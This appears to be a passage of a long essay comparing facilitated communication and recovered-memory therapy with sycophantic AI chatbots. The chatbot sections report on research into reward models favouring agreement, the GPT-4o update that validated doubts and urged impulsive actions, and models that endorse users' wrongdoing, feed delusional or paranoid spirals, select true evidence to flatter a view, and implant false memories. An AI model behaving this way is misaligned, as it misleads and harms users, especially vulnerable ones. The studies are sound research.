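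The figure of 26 possibilities is also too high for most letters. After "sunflow", a speller who knows some English hardly needs a cue. This counts partly in the participants' favour, since someone who can finish a word unaided has at least some literacy, but it means that their speed and accuracy cannot show who chose the word. The assistant had read out the text and knew the questions, and she sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it. Jaswal and colleagues compare this to the way speaking people finish each other's sentences, but a habit that is reasonable in conversation makes it harder to tell in a study who is choosing the words.

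The study would have been much more informative if someone else had read the text to the participants while the assistant was out of the room. The assistant could then have returned and held up the same board for questions about it. Jaswal avoided message-passing tests partly because an unfamiliar experiment might make participants anxious. Katharine Beals, a critic of FC who teaches in Drexel University's autism programme, asked in The Transmitter why the eye-tracking headgear would not also make them anxious.

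Faure and colleagues tried a similar approach with traditional FC by measuring the acceleration of the typist's finger, but it has the same problem. J, the girl whose mother steered her typing, also moved her own finger, but only to where her mother's hand allowed it to go.

### People who type alone

Some supporters put more weight on people who learned with an assistant and now type by themselves. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Independent typers exist*, defend studying assisted methods of teaching people to type. If someone answers an unrehearsed question while nobody touches him, holds the board or signals to him, he wrote that answer, however he learned to type. That doesn't show that he wrote the earlier, assisted messages, or that other people who use the method write theirs.

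Critics dispute some of the examples. Beals, in *ASHA 2025*, writes that one well-known typist, Jordyn Zimmerman, never used FC in any form. She also says she has never seen a video of another, Danny Whitty, typing a spontaneous answer to an unrehearsed question without help. Her second point is weaker, since he may be able to do things that nobody has filmed.

There is much less evidence for or against assisted spelling in general than there is for or against FC. A 2019 review of the Rapid Prompting Method, also by Schlosser and colleagues, found no study good enough to include. The blinded tests of the 1990s were of FC, so they do not directly show that people who point at a held-up board are following cues. Late in 2025, thirteen scientists and practitioners sympathetic to spelling told the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association that they were running "rigorous trials examining authorship"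 and hoped to present the results at its 2026 conference.

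## Why did both practices outlive the evidence?

Supporters of assisted spelling are asking for public money without waiting for those trials. One of the most prominent is Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old American who cannot talk and types while her mother holds the keyboard. According to KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed Bonker and another speller to a federal panel, the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee. In April 2026 the committee passed a resolution, partly in Bonker's words, calling "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people. The committee can only advise, but Respaut of Reuters reports that it helps guide about $2 billion a year in federal research spending.

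In July the committee circulated a draft plan that went much further. Publicly funded programmes would no longer exclude any communication method as a category, and they would keep supporting a method if "individualized, experience-based evidence" suggested that it worked for the person using it. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) objected in its *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026) that the committee had described FC and its variants without naming them. ASHA also warned that the plan would in effect stop states, schools and clinicians from keeping policies against them.

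ASHA also says that a review of assisted spelling, published that same month, did not show that spellers write their own messages. This finding is weaker than those of the FC experiments, because it does not prove that the helpers write the messages.

By early September the committee had voted to approve its plan. The Autism Society (2026) and eleven other organisations protested that members had received about 4,100 pages of public comments only the day before the meeting. The organisations disagreed about the plan's contents, so their joint objection was to the haste, not to spelling.

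The campaign has also reached the states. In California, the State Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Policy on Inclusive Communications* (2026) supports access to spelling and typing and says the services system should pay for communication support. In New York, a state senator added a condition to a disability rights bill, requiring that a method have "demonstrated results in autonomous communication". Bonker's organisation considers the bill gutted and hopes to pass it next year.

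The free quarterly Autism Spectrum News also published a special issue in July, *Giving Voice to Nonspeakers* (2026). Of the issue's 38 articles, 27 favoured FC or its variants, according to *Autism Spectrum News Issue platforms FC* on the critics' website, Facilitated Communication.

### Recovered memories as bestsellers

The idea of recovered memories has come back mainly through books. In her memoir *The Tell* (2025), Amy Griffin writes that the drug MDMA brought back memories of sexual abuse at middle school. She hired investigators, but they found nothing to support the memories. "I trusted myself," she wrote. "That was enough." In August 2026 Tavris and McNally replied that this repeated the reasoning of *The Courage to Heal*. Griffin may still be right about what happened to her.

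Tavris and McNally worry more about the psychiatrist Bessel van der Kolk, whose *The Body Keeps the Score* (2014) has been a bestseller for years and who recently signed a $10 million deal for his next book. They say he used to argue that the brain stores repressed memories intact, and when he lost that argument, he claimed that the body stores them. He also holds that memories of trauma are fragmented and that patients heal by assembling the fragments into a coherent story. A therapist who expects fragments may treat any stray image as a piece of a memory, and the client then has to imagine the rest.

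The evidence Tavris and McNally cite counts against the idea that traumatic memories are fragmented. David Rubin and colleagues asked sixty trauma survivors, half of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder, to recount their most traumatic, most positive and most important memories. The traumatic memories were as coherent as the others, and people with the disorder recounted theirs as coherently as people without it. In another study, patients' accounts of their trauma did not reliably become less fragmented during treatment.

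Sales figures are a poor guide to what therapists do, and many of van der Kolk's readers must have traumas they never forgot. The survey by Patihis and Pendergrast is better evidence that the practice continues, because some people who started therapy as recently as 2015 to 2017 reported recovering memories of abuse during it.

### When doubt counts as harm

"Believe the survivor" and "presume competence" are both good advice in some situations. Someone whose friend tells them about being raped does not need to cross-examine the friend. It is also safer for a teacher to presume that a silent child can learn, because wrongly presuming that he can't may waste his childhood, while the opposite mistake wastes some lessons.

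These rules cause trouble when people use them to settle questions of fact. A facilitator who presumes that every speller writes his own messages is no more reliable as a witness than a therapist who believes every client.

Helpers also applied the rules selectively. Many therapists did not believe clients who said they remembered no abuse, even though those clients were describing their own lives. People who presume that a speller is competent should expect that, with some practice, he can tell his mother what is on a card she hasn't seen.

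Many supporters take a request for a test as an insult. Bonker told KFF Health News that calls for such tests are disrespectful to disabled people. In Autism Spectrum News, Jared Hansen, the father of a speller, calls the demand "dehumanizing, ableist, and unethical", especially if the speller is inexperienced or does not know about the test. In the same issue, speech-language pathologist Barry Prizant recalls that after he raised some mild questions about FC at a 1991 conference, two concerned parents warned him that questioning it publicly would ruin his reputation. Such reactions discourage doubters from speaking up, so people in the field soon hear mostly from believers.

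The developers of the two best-known spelling methods have declined the kind of testing that discredited FC. Believers have also explained away bad results. The makers of *The Telepathy Tapes*, a popular podcast, showed a speller one thing and the facilitator another, and the speller typed what the facilitator had seen. The same result exposed FC in the 1990s, but the podcast presented it as evidence of telepathy.

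Janie and John Burke, two behaviour specialists who support typing, offer a more ordinary explanation in the special issue. They think that under the stress of a test, a speller's motor system may fall back on the nearest cue, such as the facilitator's gaze. That might be true, but it would mean that a glance can be enough to choose the letters. The same could happen in a classroom, a hospital or a police station, where a speller may also be under stress.

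New names also helped both practices survive. The National Autism Center (2026) complains that discredited approaches have "reemerged under new names". Facilitators are now called "communication partners", and Facilitated Communication's *A Federal Autism Committee uses coded language to call for FC* describes the committee's use of "text-based methods" in its draft. Many clinicians now speak of dissociative amnesia rather than repression. Some of the changes go beyond the name, since a spelling partner no longer holds the speller's hand. But a parent who looks up the new name may not find the old experiments, and supporters can say that nobody has tested the new method.

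The helpers also had a lot to lose. Noah Simmons, a 17-year-old who does not speak, has spent two years learning to spell with his mother, Tracy. "Im human now," he typed to a reporter while she held the keyboard. The reporter noticed that Noah often got lost when his mother stopped prompting him or holding the board, and she acknowledges that whoever holds it could be steering. If Tracy has been steering, she has lost two years of conversations with her son. A therapist who came to doubt her methods would have to face having helped break up a family.

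Many people also took the relief they felt as proof. A mother who reads "I love you" for the first time will be overjoyed whether her son wrote it or she did. A client may feel better once she has an explanation for years of misery, even if it is false. In both cases the feeling is about as likely if the belief is false as if it is true, so it should not make anyone more confident in the belief.

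### Why supporters distrust the doubters

For generations, people who reported abuse met with disbelief, including from therapists who followed Freud's later theory that such reports were often fantasies. Many survivors and their therapists remember this and hear any question about a memory as further disbelief.

Non-speaking people have a similar grievance. Ben Crimm, who now spells on a letter board, writes in Autism Spectrum News that his teachers asked him to pick out the dog from three or four animal cards. He says he could name dozens of breeds in his head, but his hand followed his eyes to the wrong card. He never got the required eight out of ten, so the school didn't let him move on.

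Crimm's account came through assisted spelling, so it cannot show that assisted spelling works. But some evidence for his complaint does not depend on a facilitator. One of the girls in the Finnish schools wrote more sensibly alone than with FC. In a recent experiment, seventeen non-speaking people wore caps that measured brain activity with infrared light. When they listened to sentences, many showed activity consistent with understanding them. The results are preliminary, and the researchers say brain imaging can only supplement direct tests of comprehension.

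Critics have not always been tactful either. A writer for Thinking Person's Guide to Autism objects that sceptics who bring up Clever Hans are treating autistic people as no more capable of language than a horse. The comparison is clearly insulting, but Pfungst's experiments are relevant because they showed that a sincere questioner can cue answers without knowing it. Von Osten would have given the same cues to someone who could do the arithmetic.

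### Authorship as a right

Prizant and Jessica Teixeira argue in the special issue that people can misjudge a speller by failing to recognise his abilities or by crediting him with his helper's words. They accept that the second worry is legitimate, but think it leads critics to neglect the first. They write that non-speaking people are especially likely to have been abused, and that it would be terrible to dismiss a true report.

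They are right that both mistakes matter, which is a reason to check. If a speller can tell his mother things she does not know, a school or a police officer has no good excuse for ignoring him. If he cannot, the people around him know they need another way to communicate with him.

Some critics go further and say that he has a right to this check. Someone whose helper unknowingly writes in his name has lost his freedom of expression, and nobody notices because he seems to be expressing himself fluently. ASHA argues that methods which do not verify authorship infringe a person's right to communicate in his own words. It is especially concerned about hospitals, where a typed message might report pain, agree to treatment or refuse it. Facilitated Communication's *It's Not A Matter of "Which Voices"* also argues that "we need to find out who's doing the talking" to make sure all voices are heard.

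Alex Le Pape's case shows what happens without such a check. Le Pape, a high school student in Pennsylvania, asked to use a letter board all day, and his school district refused. His lawyer, Nicole Reimann, describes seven years of litigation. A federal appeals court ruled that a reasonable jury could find in his favour, but no jury ever decided who was right. Prizant had interviewed Le Pape, reviewed 185 minutes of video and judged the board effective. According to Facilitated Communication, Le Pape's teachers had seen that he could not type correct answers to a history exam until his facilitator had them. A few questions that the facilitator had not heard would have been more informative than the video, on which small cues are easy to miss.

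Hansen's worry about the consequences is still serious, since a nervous or inexperienced speller might fail a test and lose his only means of communication. Testers can reduce that risk by getting his agreement, working in a familiar place and testing him on several days. If he fails, his school should not treat that as proof that he has nothing to say, or stop teaching him.

The check can be part of an ordinary conversation. Judith Croen, a psychotherapist writing in the special issue, wanted to give a 14-year-old client some privacy from his mother, who facilitated his typing. Croen typed her side of their online conversation, and the mother took off her glasses so that she couldn't read it. If the boy gave fitting answers to questions his mother could not see, that would be good evidence that he was writing the answers. Taking off her glasses would not reliably stop her from reading the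 questions, but moving the screen out of her sight would.

The federal committee wanted evidence about the individual and did not want people to wait for randomised trials. A message-passing test meets both requirements because it assesses one speller with one partner and can take less than an hour.

Recovered memories cannot be tested this directly. But a therapist can ask open questions and write down what a client remembers before anyone suggests anything. This also helps a client who really was abused, because a defence lawyer will then find it much harder to blame her memories on her therapist.

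### What limited the harm

Lawsuits restrained recovered memory therapy much more than they restrained FC. Beth Rutherford's family got $1 million from her counsellor's church. In 1994 a California jury awarded $500,000 to Gary Ramona, whose daughter had accused him after recovering memories in therapy. In 1997 Patricia Burgus, whose treatment had left her believing that she had belonged to a satanic cult, settled with a Chicago hospital and her psychiatrists for $10.6 million. Such payments gave insurers and employers good reason to ask what therapists were doing, although the insurers' influence is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the 1990s.

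A client who changes her mind about her recovered memories can sue her therapist, but an FC user cannot easily complain about his facilitator, because the complaint would have to come through her. His parents can sue, but they are often facilitators themselves or grateful to one. Parents now also go to court to make schools accept spelling, as Le Pape's did. For spelling, the nearest equivalent of the insurer is the public programme that pays for it, which is why ASHA is fighting over the wording of a non-binding plan.

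Judges had a better tool against FC because they could test who was writing. The court in the legally blind girl's case dismissed the charges after testing. But the test protects people only if somebody asks for it in time. In Michigan, fifteen years after the first American experiments, Julian Wendrow spent 80 days in jail over messages his daughter had typed with a facilitator. The case collapsed after his daughter could not answer questions the facilitator had not heard.

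When testimony rested on recovered memories, judges could only decide whether to let a jury hear it. In 1997 New Hampshire's highest court kept out the testimony of two women who had recovered memories in therapy, because the prosecution had not shown that such memories were reliable. Such a rule protects innocent defendants, but it can stop a woman from testifying about a memory that is true.

Professional bodies warned against both practices in the 1990s, with mixed results. In the survey by Patihis and Pendergrast, clients who started therapy in 2015–17 were half as likely to have recovered memories of abuse as those who started in 1990–94. The warnings, the lawsuits and the publicity may all have contributed to this difference, but the earlier clients had also had more time to recover memories.

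ASHA's warnings have deterred some families, at least for a while. Andrea Palerino writes in Autism Spectrum News that ASHA's statement was part of why she hesitated to try spelling with her daughter. She now thinks the statement was biased and wishes she had started sooner. Professional bodies can discipline their members, but they have no power over a mother who holds up a letter board at home or someone who reads *The Tell*.

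People who changed their minds could reach audiences that journals did not. Former clients such as Rutherford could describe how a false memory felt, and the facilitators from the O.D. Heck centre said on national television that they had been wrong. But few people changed their minds. Nearly everyone in the Patihis and Pendergrast survey who had recovered memories still believed them, and many had broken with the relatives who might have disputed those memories.

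Giving up the belief was probably even harder for facilitators, who also had to give up the messages. Janyce Boynton accepted the result of her test, but the facilitator in the legally blind girl's case did not.

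## How does a sycophantic chatbot strengthen a user's belief?

Janyce Boynton's expectations about abuse shaped the messages she typed with Betsy Wheaton. A chatbot has no such expectations about its user's life, but its developers usually train it partly on people's ratings of its replies, and people often like replies that agree with them.

### Why chatbots learn to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve its answers. People compare or score sample replies, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly.

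If the raters favour agreement, the reward model will probably favour it too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

A rater doesn't have to enjoy flattery for this to happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that agreement may simply seem kinder, or that the rater may share the user's mistake and mark the correction as wrong. They also work out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another, their result is:

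new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is how strongly the training pushes for high scores. Suppose the last term comes to 4. A chatbot that agreed with a mistake half the time before training will agree 80% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach about 4%. Training therefore adds the most errors on questions the chatbot already answered inconsistently.

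The same researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They scored correction higher on the rest, where picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy rarer. So training on ratings can also make a chatbot more likely to disagree.

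Human raters may be a smaller part of the problem than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between replies. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. The preference also varied between groups of raters. When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while raters recruited in five countries for another project slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

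Some developers now use AI models as raters, which can cause the same problem. The Meta researchers had a model write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small chatbot trained on twenty such sets of instructions, one at a time, agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen qualities likely to produce it.

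Training for approval may not be the whole explanation either. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models that an independent grader, not the user, would see their answers. The user's wrong suggestion still changed the answers about as much as before. The models were also more likely to follow a wrong suggestion from a supposedly reliable source than one from the user. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation, whoever makes them. This is compatible with the ratings explanation, because a habit learned from ratings could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

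The same experiments show that a low rate of agreement is not enough, because a model may also reject suggestions from reliable sources. When half the suggestions were right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and its Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

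### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in its chatbot ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering people, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

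In its early explanation, OpenAI said it believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which users sometimes give because a reply agrees with them. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

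OpenAI's tests missed the problem, partly because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

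The users' approval was weak evidence, because a flattering model would also have pleased them. A client's relief in recovered memory therapy and a parent's joy in facilitated communication were similarly weak evidence.

### What approval does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot approves of what the user has done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026). They found it in all eleven models they tested, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

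Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These percentages leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved.

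In a case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot approved rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

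Participants who received approval also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. In one experiment, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply influenced their judgment about as much either way.

The experiments had no neutral condition. Part of the one-point difference may have come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves, so it does not show how much approval alone raised their confidence. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, but the chatbot had only one person's account of each, so it had no good basis for telling people they were right.

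### How agreement builds up

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to agree. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team did not invite him to lunch, and asks whether they are excluding him on purpose. The chatbot replies that his hurt is understandable and that people sometimes leave a colleague out to send a message. He then adds that two of them stopped talking when he walked in. By now he assumes they want him gone and asks why. The chatbot suggests a motive, which gives him an explanation for the lunch even though he has learned nothing new about it.

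The chatbot's replies change too. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that each stronger statement of a belief becomes part of the conversation that shapes later replies. A language model typically receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages, each time it replies. By the third question, the conversation contains both the man's suspicion and the chatbot's agreement, and a reply that fits it is likely to agree again. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses the term "narrative debt" for what builds up when a chatbot repeatedly leaves a delusional belief unchallenged, making it harder to intervene later.

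Giving a chatbot information about the user before a conversation starts can make it more sycophantic. When the Meta researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across fourteen models, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21 points. The profiles described invented people, so the figures do not show how much a real chatbot's memory of its user affects its agreement.

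Repeated agreement can have a dramatic effect on someone who takes each instance as fresh evidence. Suppose a user starts at 50% and wrongly gives every agreement a likelihood ratio of 3, as if the chatbot were three times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one:

| Agreements | Odds that the belief is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
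| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

Even a belief that the user thought had only a 1% chance of being true would reach 71% after five agreements.

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, the correct ratio is 1 and the user should still be at 50%. Even if the first agreement did deserve a ratio of 3, the next four would add little, because the chatbot's input now includes its earlier answer. If it was certain to repeat that answer, the user should stop at 75%. Five agreements could justify 99.6% if they came from five experts who had each looked into the matter separately, but not if they came from one expert asked five times.

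### A rational user in a simulation

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether even a user who reasons perfectly could fall into a delusional spiral. Researchers use this term for a long chatbot exchange in which a user grows ever more certain of a false belief.

In the model, there is one question with two possible answers. Their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the true answer is that they are safe. The user starts at 50%, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

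1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation picks at random according to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot sends one message. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it sends whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making up the evidence. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
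4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks its evidence at random and reports it truthfully.

Each message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Once messages pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by twelve, the user is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1.

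With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), an unlucky run of misleading evidence could cause a catastrophic spiral, but with these settings the chance was below 1%. At π = 0.1, when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round in ten, catastrophic spirals were more common than chance could explain. At π = 1, they happened in half of all conversations. A chatbot that always panders gives the user no information about vaccines, so its replies just reinforce her early opinions, which are as likely to be false as true.

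This chatbot never tries to persuade the user of anything. When Betsy Petersen doubted her memories, her therapist explained the doubt away, whereas this chatbot would have supported it. But as the user becomes more certain of her belief, she voices fewer doubts for the chatbot to support.

Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. False information was therefore more dangerous when it followed the user's opinion.

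For a realistic value of π, they cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy rates of 50–70% in leading models. This is only a rough guide, because agreeing with a user on a test question is different from choosing the most persuasive evidence for whatever the user has just said.

### Why true statements can still mislead

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Their version could report only true evidence, but it still chose the piece that best supported the user's stated view. Suppose one headline reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just said that vaccines worry her, the chatbot mentions the allergic reaction.

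In the model, a piece of evidence picked at random points to danger 40% of the time. But the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, and 64% of the time at least one of them points to danger. In those cases, if the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot can back her up with something true. This misleads her because she treats the evidence as random, when the chatbot chose it to match what she said.

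A true opinion still has an advantage, because the chatbot can find support for it 84% of the time. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, a user who is 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous will receive more evidence for safety than for danger. But once she is more than about 71% sure, she voices that opinion so often that most of what she hears supports it. Starting from 50%, three more messages for danger than for safety will take her past that point. In the simulations, limiting the chatbot to the truth made catastrophic spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose, even at π = 0.1.

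The researchers also tried warning the user. She knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but didn't know how often, so she had to work out its sycophancy rate and the truth about vaccines at the same time. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Spirals declined when π was above 0.5, because she could easily spot a chatbot that nearly always pandered to her.

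A warned user had more trouble with the chatbot that told only the truth than with the one that made things up, because selective truths are harder to recognise as pandering. When π was 0.2 or higher, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, even if the user was warned and the chatbot told only the truth.

But the danger to the warned user was small. If someone starts out 50% sure and reasons perfectly about a chatbot whose possible strategies she understands, she will wrongly become 99% sure in at most about one in a hundred conversations, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible. The figure of one half comes from a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" is true of both users but much less worrying for the warned one. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase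 in risk could harm many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Real people are also probably worse than the warned user at judging how sycophantic their chatbot is.

The model leaves out much of what happens in a real conversation. The user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, though a friend or doctor might well correct her. She has no feelings about the answer and no attachment to the chatbot. The chatbot responds only to her latest opinion, so its earlier agreement has no effect on it. It also offers only single pieces of evidence, whereas a real chatbot can supply arguments, motives and a whole theory. Some of these omissions lead the model to overstate the risk, and others to understate it. The researchers chose the starting belief and the strength of the evidence arbitrarily, and say that other values change the rates but not the overall pattern. The simulations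 therefore show that sycophancy can mislead a careful reasoner, but not how often it misleads real people.

### When both sides have biases

Dohnány and colleagues describe a process in which the tendencies of users and chatbots strengthen each other, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, and to reason towards conclusions they find comforting. They may also treat a fluent program as a friend who understands them. Chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt their manner to them.

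Unlike the rational model, this account predicts that some people are at greater risk than others. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Lonely people may spend more time with a chatbot and have fewer friends to check their ideas with. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of the account is speculative and that nobody knows how common the process is.

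Dohnány and colleagues tested it with 300 simulated conversations about the missed lunch invitation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated how paranoid each message was. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. But no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, so the result is better evidence of how GPT-4o-mini continues a paranoid conversation than of how people respond to one.

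Dohnány and colleagues' name for this, *technological folie à deux*, has also drawn criticism. In the traditional psychiatric diagnosis of *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close who is not psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot cannot be insane, so the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate". This is a fair criticism of the label but not of the feedback loop, which does not require the chatbot to believe anything. Dohnány and colleagues describe a chatbot's "beliefs" as shorthand for the role it plays.

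A more serious objection is that the chatbot may only have echoed a delusion that would have developed the same way without it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using chat logs from nineteen people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones.

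This supports the idea that a chatbot's agreement helps to keep a conversation delusional. But the analysis shows only which kinds of messages tended to precede others. A week without sleep, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional whatever the chatbot replied, and the sleep loss might not be apparent from the logs.

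## What happens to people who talk to agreeable chatbots?

Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the original mall experiment, has also worked on two experiments that tested whether chatbots can distort memory. In the first, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop, without letting them pause it (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024).

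The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups of fifty. One group had no interview. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera near the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. The third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script and made no comments. The fourth got them from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on the answers. The researchers told the last two groups that they were talking to a police chatbot.

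If a participant said yes to the camera question, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this was correct. It added that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and it praised the participant's attention to detail. All four groups answered questions about the video shortly afterwards and again a week later:

| Type of interview | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
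|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be due to chance, so it probably mattered little that a chatbot asked the questions. The comments had more effect, as they did on Wells and Bradfield's witnesses.

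People interviewed by the commenting chatbot accepted more false details than people who had not been interviewed, but the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 within a week. It shrank because the people who had not been interviewed accepted more false details the second time. They may have picked some up from the researchers' follow-up questions, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

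Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone answered on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale. As in the Irish mall experiment, this method can count beliefs as memories. A participant who trusted the police chatbot might say yes without picturing any car.

The chatbot was not exactly sycophantic either. The researchers had instructed it to treat the false details as facts, which made it more like a therapist who is sure that her client was abused. When one participant said they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have", whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the participant later reported seeing one.

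In the second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. Discussing false information may therefore make it more memorable than reading it does, though a conversation may also hold people's attention for longer.

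In both experiments, the researchers chose the falsehoods and had the chatbot pass them on. The results show that a chatbot can implant errors in people's memories, but not how often ordinary chatbots do so. An ordinary chatbot isn't given falsehoods to repeat, and it usually has only the user's partial memory to work from. Researchers could test its effect on memory by filming an event, letting people discuss it with an unmodified chatbot, and checking their later accounts against the film.

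### Calls about ritual abuse

In March 2026 the National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), a British charity that runs a support line for adults, described a change in its calls that recalls the 1990s more directly. Its chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, said reports of organised ritual abuse had been rising steadily for 18 months. The term covers abuse by groups that use rituals, sometimes satanic ones, to control their victims. According to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of ‘satanic’ organised ritual abuse, say experts*, callers had begun telling the charity, "I was referred to you by ChatGPT". Shaw said people were using the chatbot "as a form of therapy and exploration".

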